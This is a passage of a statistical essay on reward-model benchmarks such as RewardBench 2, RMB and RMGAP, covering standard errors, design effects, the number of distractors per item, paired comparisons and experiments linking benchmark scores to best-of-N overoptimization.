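The separation between correct and wrong answers doesn't depend on the number of distractors, at least when all the distractors come from the same pool. This makes it a better scale for comparing formats. The delta method converts an error on one scale into an error on another by dividing by the slope that connects them:

standard error of d′ ≈ standard error of the score / (change in score per unit of d′).

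At a separation of 1, the slope is 0.22 for pairs and 0.32 for best-of-4 items, so an increase of 0.1 in separation adds 2.2 points to the pair score and 3.2 to the best-of-4 score. Dividing the binomial errors by these slopes gives the standard error of the estimated separation, which is 1.94/√n for pairs and 1.57/√n for best-of-4 items. The best-of-4 score has the wider error bar in percentage points, but it measures separation more precisely because it rises so much faster as separation increases.

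Precision grows with the square root of the number of items, so the squared ratio of these errors is the number of pair items that one larger item can replace. For a best-of-4 item at separation 1, this is (1.94/1.57)², or about 1.5. The table gives this value for three formats, with the value per answer in brackets, scaled so that an answer in a pair item counts as 1.

| Answers per item | Separation 0 | Separation 1 | Separation 2 |
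|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 (0.75) | 1.36 (0.91) | 1.57 (1.05) |
| 4 | 1.11 (0.55) | 1.53 (0.77) | 1.94 (0.97) |
| 10 | 0.83 (0.17) | 1.70 (0.34) | 2.90 (0.58) |

Best-of-4 items are more informative than pairs at all three levels, but only by about 11 percent for models near chance. Items with ten answers are less informative than pairs for models near chance, because weak models fail nearly all of them. They are very informative about strong models, whose pair scores are close to the maximum.

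A best-of-4 item uses twice as many answers as a pair item but gives less than twice the information until the separation is slightly above 2. A builder who can find new prompts as easily as new wrong answers should therefore use more pair items, or three-answer items if the reward models are strong.

Prompts and distractors usually differ in cost. If a prompt with a verified correct answer costs one unit, best-of-4 items are better value at separation 1 when each distractor costs less than about 0.36 units. This threshold falls to 0.06 near chance and rises to 0.89 at separation 2. Distractors that a language model writes and a program checks might cost very little, but those that need expert review could easily exceed the threshold.

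These values assume that the extra distractors are as good as the first one and that every prompt has the same separation. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so the values are more useful for seeing the trade-off than for choosing the size of a benchmark.

### Averaging the comparisons inside an item

Mean pairwise accuracy uses all three comparisons in a best-of-4 item, so it estimates separation slightly more precisely than all-or-nothing scoring. At separation 1, the standard error of the estimate is 1.42/√n with mean pairwise accuracy and 1.57/√n with all-or-nothing scoring. The advantage is larger near chance (1.32/√n against 1.68/√n) and almost disappears at separation 2 (1.81/√n against 1.86/√n), where a failed item rarely has more than one lost comparison.

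Averaging is better on statistical grounds alone, but a precise estimate of separation may not be the best predictor of how well a reward model will work in use. In one controlled experiment, the all-or-nothing score predicted this better.

Averaging also makes it easy to report an error bar that is too small. A tester who turns 160 best-of-4 items into 480 pairs does not have 480 independent results, since the three pairs from each item share a correct answer. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

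design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. The variance of the average is larger than the formula for independent results implies by this factor.

For comparisons that share a correct answer, ρ equals the variance of C divided by q(1 − q), where C is the probability that a prompt's correct answer beats a random distractor and q is the average of C. For a reward model that scores at random, ρ is 1/3. The design effect is then 1.67 for three comparisons and 3.67 for nine, so the true standard error is 1.3 or 1.9 times the result of a calculation that treats the comparisons as independent. Three comparisons give as much information as 1.8 independent pairs, nine give as much as about 2.5, and adding more distractors can never raise this above three.

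If prompts differ in difficulty, the results are more strongly correlated. With a separation of 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, ρ rises to 0.46, and nine comparisons provide less information than two independent pairs.

When every prompt has the same number of comparisons, the tester can average the results within each prompt and compute the standard error from the spread of those averages, with n equal to the number of prompts. Miller gives a more general formula, the clustered standard error, for groups of unequal size. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 percent larger.

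Grouping can also affect whole items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics problems generated by varying the details in templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points on 100 problems drawn evenly from ten templates. Problems from the same template were very alike, with a ρ of about 0.74.

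Qiu also tested whether a small pilot could predict the increase. For the most concentrated sample, the simple design effect predicted a ratio of 2.77, while the measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap came from the comparison sample, which used a large part of a limited pool of templates and so varied less than the textbook formula assumes. Accounting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

Reward model benchmarks may also contain groups of related items that nobody counts. To build the precise instruction items of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues added constraints from an existing taxonomy to people's prompts. If a reward model cannot detect whether an answer avoids the letter u, it may fail every item with this constraint. For example, if the 160 items used 40 constraints four times each, and the correlation ρ between items sharing a constraint were 0.2, the design effect would be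 1.6 and the standard error would be about a quarter larger than the binomial formula gives.

### Error bars for RewardBench 2

The precise instruction domain has the fewest best-of-4 items, 160, and so the largest binomial error. At a score of 40 percent, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/160), or 3.9 points, and the 95 percent interval is about 32 to 48. Several leading reward models score within that range.

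The highest overall score that Malik and colleagues report is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a language model used as a judge, comes second with 82.1. The table adds binomial standard errors to their scores. These errors are only approximate for the ties domain, because its score combines accuracy with a measure of the margins between answers.

| Domain | Items | Skywork V2 | LMUnit |
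|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 ± 1.7 | 87.2 ± 1.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 ± 3.7 | 54.4 ± 3.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 ± 3.1 | 72.7 ± 3.3 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | 91.3 ± 1.3 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 ± 0.6 | 96.8 ± 0.8 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 ± 3.9 | 90.1 ± 3.0 |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.1 |

Since the six domains have equal weight, the standard error of the overall score is

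(1/6) × √(sum of the six squared standard errors).

For a score of 84.1 percent on 1,865 items, the binomial formula would give a standard error of 0.85 points. This is too small because the three smallest domains have 24 percent of the items but half of the weight. Those domains contribute about 91 percent of the variance in the Skywork model's average, so doubling the number of focus items would hardly change the error bar.

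The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 1.5 points here. The 95 percent interval for the 2-point lead runs from about −0.9 to +5.0. This includes zero, so by this calculation the lead could be due to chance.

Almost all of the Skywork model's lead over LMUnit comes from the precise instruction items. Skywork passed about 106 of the 160 and LMUnit about 87, and those 19 items add 2 points to its overall lead. In the other five domains, Skywork's advantages in safety, mathematics and focus nearly cancel out LMUnit's in ties and factuality.

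The result also depends heavily on the ties domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out because the domain's items don't fit the format of one correct answer and three wrong ones. If we do the same, the averages become 84.7 and 80.5, and the lead is 4.2 points with a standard error of about 1.5. That is large enough to show which model is better at best-of-4 items without a more sensitive method, whereas the difference in the official ranking, which includes ties, is not conclusive.

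Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models, and the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be too high than too low. They also tried two prompting methods for general language models and reported the better result, which slightly favors those models in the comparison.

Later papers have used the same scores to make finer distinctions. In a table in *Skill-RM* (2026), the Skywork model scores 84.1, which is 1.8 points higher than a system that judges answers using written criteria. A 1.8-point gap in an unpaired comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison above.

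### Small domains

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with known accuracies to test how often such intervals contain the true value on small benchmarks. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often.

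The binomial formula for standard error fails most obviously near 0 and 100 percent. If a reward model passes all 30 items in a small domain, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 percent. In this example, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 89 to 100 percent.

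On RewardBench 2, the choice between the Wilson interval and the usual one matters little for middling scores. For 64 passes out of 160, the Wilson interval is 32.7 to 47.7 percent and the usual one is 32.4 to 47.6. The two differ slightly more on the focus domain, where the Skywork model scored 98.4 percent. There the Wilson interval is 96.8 to 99.2 and the usual one is 97.3 to 99.5. Bowyer and colleagues also advise testers to treat each subtask of a large benchmark separately, since its questions don't come from the same distribution as the rest. By that standard, RewardBench 2 is six tests, three of which have fewer than 200 items.

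Some users test on even fewer items. *Beyond Rubrics* uses 100 items from each of the five best-of-4 domains to develop its judging instructions and tests on the rest, which include 60 precise instruction items and 83 mathematics items. A score of 40 percent on 60 items has a standard error of 6.3 points.

Its results are averages over three runs. A judge that writes out its reasoning may choose differently each time, and averaging reduces that variation but can't correct for an unusually easy or hard set of prompts. In an example by Miller, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited reruns remove only two thirds of the variance. An ordinary reward model gives the same score every time, so rerunning it on the same items doesn't reduce the error.

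### Comparing two models on the same items

The calculation for the 2-point lead treated the scores as if each model had answered a different set of prompts. They answered the same ones, and this allows a more precise comparison. If a prompt is unusually hard, both models will tend to fail it, and the failure cancels out in the difference. Miller recommends computing the difference on each item and taking the standard error of those differences. This is equivalent to

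SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r · SE_A · SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results.

When two models are compared on pass-or-fail items, only the items on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. On the 160 precise instruction items, the Skywork model passed 19 more than LMUnit. If the models failed independently, we would expect Skywork alone to pass about 48 items and LMUnit alone to pass about 29. The standard error of the 11.9-point difference would then be 5.4 points, the same as in the unpaired calculation. But the scores would be the same if Skywork alone passed 29 items and LMUnit alone passed 10. The standard error would then be 3.8 points, and the difference would be much more convincing.

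The published averages don't show which of these cases holds, which is a good reason to publish results for each item. If the correlation were 0.5 in every domain, the value in Miller's worked example, the standard error of the overall 2-point lead would fall from 1.5 to about 1.07, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval would be almost zero. A slightly higher correlation would make the lead significant.

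The same reasoning tells a builder how many items to collect. To detect a true difference of δ between two models 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the builder needs about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the item differences)/δ².

Miller uses this to recommend at least 1,000 questions, enough to detect a 3-point difference. The example uses graded scores between 0 and 1, and the differences between the models' scores have a variance of 1/9. With pass-or-fail results, the differences vary more. If both models score near 60 percent and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.24, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,100 items. With 160 items, the smallest difference that the test would reliably detect is about 11 points. For the overall RewardBench 2 score, it is about 3 points.

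Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals for paired differences are also too narrow on such small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the pairing. This problem matters more for RewardBench 2's single domains than for its overall average.

### How many options exam writers use

Exam researchers have spent about a century studying the similar question of how many answers a multiple-choice question should offer. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of this research, Michael Rodriguez concluded that three are best in most settings. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes the recommendation as one correct answer and two plausible distractors. Going from four options to three raised the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points. It also slightly improved discrimination (how well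 an item separates strong students from weak ones), by 0.03, and the reliability of the whole test, by 0.02.

The main reason is that exam writers struggle to write a third good distractor. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 four-option questions from nursing exams in Hong Kong. They counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5 percent of students chose it and weaker students chose it more often than stronger ones. Only 52 percent of the 1,542 distractors met this standard, and 10 percent were not chosen by any student. All three distractors functioned in just 14 percent of the questions.

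Medical exams show the same pattern. Kilgour and Tayyaba (2015), in *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams*, found that 55 percent of the distractors in 480 five-option questions at Cardiff University were each chosen by fewer than 5 percent of students. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports 68 percent for Swiss exams.

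An implausible distractor lowers the nominal baseline without making the item harder for a model with some knowledge. Suppose a best-of-4 item has one good distractor and two absurd ones. A reward model that scores at random passes 25 percent of the time. But a model with a separation of 1 from the good distractor and a very large separation from the absurd ones passes 76 percent of the time, the same as on a pair item. The item also provides the same information as a pair item, which is about two thirds of what a best-of-4 item with three good distractors would provide. Correcting for chance with the nominal baseline of 25 percent gives a score of 68 percent. Using a baseline of 50 percent, which better describes the model's choice, gives 52 percent.

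This explains how exams can lose options and remain about as reliable. Kilgour and Tayyaba simulated removing the least popular distractors by randomly reassigning the students who had chosen them to the remaining options. Average scores rose from 68 percent with five options to 71 percent with three, and reliability stayed at 0.81. By their account, a similar simulation in the Swiss study markedly reduced reliability, but it moved all those students to the correct answer. The results probably differ more because of these assumptions than because of the exams.

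Removing options doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good. *Decreasing the options’ number in multiple choice questions* reports that 56 percent of distractors failed to function in a five-option medical test and 44 percent in a three-option test. The evidence for limiting distractors that nobody chooses is stronger than the evidence for using three options. Tarrant and colleagues found that questions separated strong students from weak ones better as the number of functioning distractors rose, up to the maximum of three. They warn that this is partly true by definition, because a distractor must attract weaker students to count as functioning.

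The analogy between students and reward models fails in several respects. Students compare the options, eliminate some and guess among the rest. In Kilgour and Tayyaba's survey, 60 percent said they often guessed between the last two options, and only 4 percent said they often guessed among all five. An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately and would give the same scores on a second attempt, so it may pass a hard item by coincidence but never by guessing as a student does.

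A reward model can also score far below the chance baseline, which random guessing would rarely do on a long test. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on reversed preferences, and one scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Less extreme drops below chance can occur when distractors have a feature that a reward model overrates, such as length. A chance-level score of 25 percent may therefore come from a model that has learned a good deal about answer quality but has a strong bias.

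Exams also differ from reward model tests because extra options take up students' time. Much of the case for three-option exams is that students can answer more questions per hour. That doesn't apply to reward models, though the builder still has to write and check the extra distractors. An exam also records only the option each student picked, while a reward model's scores rank all four answers. A tester can therefore find weak distractors directly, by counting how many reward models score each one above the correct answer, and can also use near misses.

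## Published scoreboards: the same models under both formats

Zhou and colleagues scored 19 models on both pairs and lists in RMB, so their results provide a check on the arithmetic. RMB has 3,197 prompts from real users, and 14 language models wrote the answers. The labels are GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, for helpfulness or harmlessness. Each list has two to five losers. The table shows scores for four of the models, in percent.

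| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 61.3 | 28.9 | 60.2 | 24.9 |

The paper reports an average decline of 17.5% from pairs to lists. This must mean percentage points, since the relative decline in its table is about a quarter.

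ArmoRM and Gemini score almost the same on harmlessness pairs, but ArmoRM leads by 20 points on lists. The difference probably comes from how the two models evaluate answers. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model that gives each answer a score. Gemini is used as a judge that reads two answers and picks one. For a list, it compares the winner with each loser separately and must pick the winner every time to get the item right.

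If those comparisons were independent, a model with 66 percent on pairs would pass at most 44 percent of lists, and fewer if many lists had more than two losers. ArmoRM does better than that because all its comparisons share one score for the winner. Gemini does worse. Zhou and colleagues note that judges sometimes gave neutral outputs on harmlessness because of their safety policies, and a single neutral output fails a list. The chance baseline is also lower for judges. Random scores pass a third of the lists with two losers, but a judge that picks at random in each comparison passes only a quarter.

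The two RMB sets don't contain the same comparisons, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Zhou and colleagues paired only answers whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points, and they balanced the sizes of the gaps. For the lists, they required only that the winner be rated higher than at least two other answers. If the lists contain more comparisons with large rating gaps, the decline understates how much extra losing answers lower a score.

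The labels are also noisy. In a sample that three people checked, GPT-4's labels matched the human choice on 75 percent of helpfulness pairs and 78 percent of harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o agrees with the labels more often than that. Each list depends on several of these labels being right, so some of the decline may come from bad labels rather than bad reward models.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models*. They built a reward model that draws many scores for each answer and averages them, then ran it on RMB with two candidates per item and with three. The score fell from 80.0 to 68.2 percent on helpfulness and from 74.5 to 62.5 percent on harmlessness. The formula for normally distributed scores predicts 68.7 and 61.4, each within about a point of the actual score. Squaring the two-candidate scores, as if the comparisons were independent, gives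 64 and 55.

The same table has results on PPE, where the candidates are samples from a language model. The score rises from 51.2 percent with two candidates to 57.6 percent with 32, as it can in best-of-N sampling.

### Two entries that look like a misprint

In RMB's main table, two judges oddly have identical harmlessness scores in both formats. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scores 61.4 in each, and its 8B version scores 57.8. On helpfulness, both score more than 11 points lower in the list format.

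A model's pair and list scores could be identical if, whenever it got one comparison in a list wrong, it got the rest wrong too. It would be surprising for this to produce matches to three digits for two models, on sets with different comparisons. The appendix also reports an average harmlessness decline of 22.2 points for judges and a standard deviation of 6.9 points for harmlessness pair scores, but the printed scores give 19.3 and 7.5. Both discrepancies would disappear if the critics' true pair scores were about 16 points higher, on average, than the table shows. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the list scores into the pair column.

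This affects two of the paper's findings. Zhou and colleagues report that the rankings from pairs and lists correlate at 0.93 for helpfulness but only 0.65 for harmlessness. Without the two critics, the harmlessness correlation is 0.91. They also conclude that critic models do better on lists than on pairs, but for harmlessness that conclusion depends on the same two entries.

### Does a wider spread mean better discrimination?

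Scores on RMB's lists vary more from model to model than scores on its pairs. For helpfulness, the standard deviation across the 19 models is 12.1 points on lists and 7.6 on pairs; for harmlessness, it is 13.2 on lists and 6.9 on pairs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that lists distinguish better between models.

That depends on the spread relative to the error, not on the spread alone. Correcting the helpfulness pair scores for chance doubles their standard deviation to 15.2 points, which is more than the lists have, even though the models' answers stay the same.

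RMB has 10,067 helpfulness pairs and 2,109 helpfulness lists. At the average scores, the binomial standard error is 0.43 points for pairs and 1.08 for lists. Measured in standard errors, the spread between models is larger on pairs (about 18) than on lists (about 11).

This understates the pairs' standard error, because nearly five pairs share each prompt. If two results from the same prompt have a correlation of 1/3, the pairs' standard error rises to about 0.65 points and their spread falls to about 12 standard errors, roughly the same as for the lists. For harmlessness, where almost seven pairs share a prompt, the same correction gives a spread of about 7 standard errors for pairs and 10 for lists. The true correlation could be higher or lower than 1/3, so the published figures aren't enough to determine which set is better at telling models apart.

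Comparing the formats item by item is kinder to lists. Taking both spread and error into account, one helpfulness list is worth

(12.1/7.6)² × (0.188/0.245) ≈ 1.9

independent pairs, where 0.188 and 0.245 are p(1 − p) at the average pair and list scores. But the judges produce much of this advantage. Among the eight ordinary reward models, the standard deviations are 10.7 points on lists and 8.7 on pairs, and a list is worth only about 1.2 pairs. That is a poor return for an item with at least three answers.

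### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. RewardBench 2 has four answers per item instead of two, but it also has new prompts and three new domains: factuality, precise instructions and ties.

The formula for normal scores roughly estimates how far the format alone would lower a score. The table applies it to five of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and tested on both benchmarks. They deliberately made the last three poor by training them on preference data with reversed labels.

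| Reward model | RewardBench | Predicted best-of-4 score | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two data sets | 88.9 | 76 | 72.6 |
| Based on Tulu 3 8B, one data set | 78.8 | 59 | 60.0 |
| Deliberately poor | 67.9 | 44 | 41.4 |
| Deliberately poor | 54.2 | 29 | 22.1 |
| Deliberately poor | 21.9 | 6 | 6.1 |

The 14 ordinary models average 82.9 on RewardBench. The formula converts this to 66, and their actual average on RewardBench 2 is 63.8, so the switch from two answers to four could account for most of the drop.

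The counting argument, however, allows a best-of-4 score anywhere from 49 to 83 percent for the same pair accuracy, and the domains of RewardBench 2 differ widely in difficulty under a single format. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averages 86 percent on mathematics, safety and focus, the domains that continue those of earlier benchmarks, and 66 percent on the three new domains. The formula may fit well partly because hard new domains and easy old ones offset each other.

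The safety items show another cause of low scores. In *Beyond Rubrics*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.0 percent on these items with a plain prompt. With written instructions that a language model had derived from 100 of them, it scored 96.4 percent on the rest. The number of answers was the same both times. The judge seems to have lost most of the points it missed with the plain prompt because it didn't know the benchmark's standard for when to refuse.

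The two benchmarks rank the 17 models in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.97. The poor models inflate this figure, because any sensible test would put them at the bottom, but the correlation is still 0.90 without them. The correlation with the correctness part of PPE is 0.97 for RewardBench and 0.95 for RewardBench 2. On these models, the pair benchmark therefore agrees with a test on sampled answers at least as well as the best-of-4 benchmark does.

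For models from other developers, scores on the two versions are less closely related. Malik and colleagues suspect that some of those developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. If so, part of the drop in these models' scores comes from losing an unearned advantage, which a fresh set of pairs would also have removed.

A high correlation doesn't show which format is better. It would stay at 0.97 if every model lost exactly 20 points, or if one benchmark had much larger error bars per item but enough items to make up for it.

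### How a model can score 6 percent

The worst of the deliberately poor models scores 6.1 percent, far below the chance baseline. It learned from the reversed labels which features separate good answers from bad ones, and it gives the good answers low scores.

Multiplying all the model's scores by −1 would reverse every comparison and raise its RewardBench score from 21.9 to 78.1, about the same as the ordinary reward models built on the same base model and data, which score between 76 and 79. We can't convert its RewardBench 2 score of 6.1 percent this way, because that score counts only the items on which the model ranked the correct answer first. With the signs reversed, the model would pass the items on which it had ranked the correct answer last.

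The middle one of the three poor models is different. It scored 22.1 on RewardBench 2 and 54.2 on RewardBench, both close to chance, so it seems barely able to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Ordinary reward models can also rank answers backwards in particular areas. On RMB's prompts about sex, some models score above 70 percent and others score below chance. One possible reason is that the low-scoring models have learned to reward detailed, cooperative answers, while the labels on these prompts often favor more cautious ones.

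### RewardMATH changes the order

In the results so far, models mostly keep their rankings when the format changes, except on RewardMATH. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b is among the top models on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scores below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, the lowest-ranked model on RewardBench. Internlm2-7b-reward ranks first on RewardMATH.

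RewardMATH's nine distractors alone could cause such a reversal if the Oasst model overrates a small share of wrong answers. But the solutions changed as well. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. People tend to skip steps, so a reward model can pass without checking any mathematics, by preferring solutions with fewer steps. RewardMATH was designed to remove this difference. Its paper also cites findings that about 20 percent of the annotations in the data set underlying RewardBench's mathematics part are wrong.

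A model with only 1.4 billion parameters seems more likely to have topped a mathematics ranking through a shortcut than through skill. The change in the solutions probably explains much of its fall, but the scoreboard doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the number of distractors.

Internlm2-7b-reward ranks first on RewardMATH but scores 53.4 on RewardBench 2, which also has several wrong answers per item. That is 13 points below ArmoRM in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. The two benchmarks have similar formats, but RewardMATH consists only of mathematics and RewardBench 2 mostly tests other skills. This suggests that a benchmark's subject matter can matter more than the number of answers per item.

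### RMGAP: the same answers in both formats

*RMGAP* comes closest to a fair comparison because it uses the same answers for pairs and best-of-4 items. It has 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles, for example a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that the answer fits best. The other three answers serve as distractors, which are wrong only for the person asking.

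The benchmark also measures consistency. Each prompt has two paraphrases, and a reward model is consistent on a prompt if it ranks the four answers the same way for all three versions. Random rankings would match about once in 576 attempts.

| Model and method | Pairs | Best-of-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores each answer | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four answers | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
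| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering yes | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The full results cover 24 combinations of model and method, which rank in almost the same order under both formats (rank correlation above 0.99). The only differences are four swaps between neighbors that differ by at most 1.7 points on pairs.

The spread is also nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points on pairs and 10.2 on best-of-4 items, whereas RMB's spread was much wider on lists. This fits the theory, because many of the models here score close to chance, where additional distractors widen the gaps between models only slightly.

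The Skywork model's drop from 70 percent on pairs to 49 percent on best-of-4 items is about what we would expect from its pair accuracy. A model with 70 percent on pairs should get about 47 percent on best-of-4 items if its scores follow the normal formula, and a slightly higher result is what we would expect if some prompts are easier than others. *RMGAP* interprets the drop more pessimistically, as a sign that reward models can't reliably find the best answer among several, and warns that high pair accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to good selection. But the drop is not evidence of a separate weakness, since both scores are low because the model is not very good at this task.

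Models without any relevant knowledge score about the same as random guessing. RM-Mistral-7B scores 50.0 on pairs and 25.2 on best-of-4 items. It gets 59.6 on RewardBench 2, so it can evidently recognize some better answers, but not which style suits a request. Llama-3.1-8B scores only 30.0 and 9.6 when it rates each answer separately, because its whole-number ratings often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as a loss, not because it prefers the wrong answers.

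The Skywork model and Qwen3-235B score almost the same in both formats, but the Skywork model is more consistent, keeping the same ranking across paraphrases more than three times as often. A developer choosing between them would learn more by rewording the prompts than by adding a fifth answer.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, tests reward models on pairs, triplets and quadruplets of reports. It checks whether the model ranks the best report first and, under a stricter rule, whether it puts all the reports in the right order. With four reports, random scores meet the stricter rule one time in 24 on average, and the usual rule one time in four.

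### How much headroom is left

In 2025, Malik and colleagues recorded a score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2, but this is no longer the highest score. *Skill-RM* ranks it second in its comparison. In *Beyond Rubrics*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 86.8 with the written instructions described above, compared with 68.3 with a plain prompt.

The 86.8 isn't directly comparable with the 84.1, because it leaves out ties and the items behind the instructions. Without ties, the Skywork model averages 84.7. The lead is then about 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the two are practically level.

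The top models still have some 13 to 16 points of headroom, spread unevenly across domains. The table compares the Skywork model's result in each domain with the best result by any system in these papers.

| Domain | Skywork V2 8B | Best result | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 76.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with instructions (60 items) |
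| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.9 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 98.4 | Skywork V2 8B |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.6 | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b |
| Average | 84.1 | 89.8 | |

A system that matched the best result everywhere would score about 90. The general language models that Malik and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so newer ones may well have less room to improve than the table suggests.

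Scores in safety and focus have little room to rise, even though each item has three wrong answers. If the Skywork model passed every item it now fails in both domains, its overall score would rise by only 0.8 points. Precise instructions account for 5.6 of the 15.9 points it lacks for a perfect score, more than any other domain.

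## Controlled experiments on the number of wrong answers and the scoring rule

When two benchmarks rank reward models differently, the number of wrong answers per problem is rarely their only difference. In a controlled experiment, a tester keeps the problems and the reward models the same and changes only the test design. The tester can then check which design best predicts what happens when a developer uses the reward models.

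Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind for their 2025 paper on overoptimization. They built 16 tests from MATH500, a set of 500 high-school mathematics problems, and used them to test 14 reward models. Nine of the models score a whole solution at once, and five are process reward models, which score each step. For those five, they took the geometric mean of the step scores. Two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B (a mathematics specialist) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a general model), generated the answers for the outcome measure.

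### The degree of overoptimization

Each policy wrote 1,024 answers to every problem, and each reward model scored them all, which took more than 500,000 scores per reward model. These scores give the result of best-of-N sampling for any N up to 1,024. Kim and colleagues plotted the quality of the selected answer against x, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and fitted the curve

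R(x) = x(α − βx),

a shape that Leo Gao and colleagues had found in earlier experiments. The constant α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down.

Let f(x) be the curve for selection by a perfect standard and g(x) the curve for selection by the reward model. The degree of overoptimization is

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

where both integrals run from no selection to the largest N. The standard can be either the true correctness of the answers or the scores of the strongest reward model. All values of γ below use correctness.

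A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as someone who knows the correct answers. A reward model that does no better than random choice has a flat curve at zero and a γ of 1, and one that does worse has a γ above 1. With the Mistral policy, γ ranges from 0.416 to 0.994 across the 14 models. Despite its name, γ mostly measures how much of the possible gain a reward model misses, so it can be high even if quality never falls as N grows.

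The curve used to calculate γ may not have quite the right shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed KL divergence. Under this law, the gain levels off once K exceeds log M, but the fitted curve can only rise and then fall. The misfit would affect all 14 models, so it probably changes their γ values more than their ranking.

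### Sixteen tests of the same reward models

The table gives r² for each test, which is the share of the variation in γ among the reward models that a linear fit on their test scores explains. "Rewritten" means GPT-4o turned the human solution into a step-by-step one, and "random" means the answers came from a varied pool of language models.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring rule | r², Mistral | r², Llama |
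|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1, GPT-4 without RLHF | pair | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Human | 1, Gemma 2 27B | pair | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| Human | 1, Qwen1.5 7B | pair | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| Human | 1, random | pair | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| Rewritten | 1, GPT-4 without RLHF | pair | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| Rewritten | 1, Gemma 2 27B | pair | 0.497 | 0.399 |
| Rewritten | 1, Qwen1.5 7B | pair | 0.683 | 0.453 |
| Rewritten | 1, random | pair | 0.820 | 0.601 |
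| Rewritten | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | all-or-nothing | 0.214 | 0.068 |
| Rewritten | 3, random | all-or-nothing | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | averaged pairs | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3, random | averaged pairs | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| Rewritten | 9, random | all-or-nothing | 0.936 | 0.804 |
| Rewritten | 9, random | averaged pairs | 0.854 | 0.637 |
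| 3, random | 3, random | all-or-nothing | 0.943 | 0.841 |
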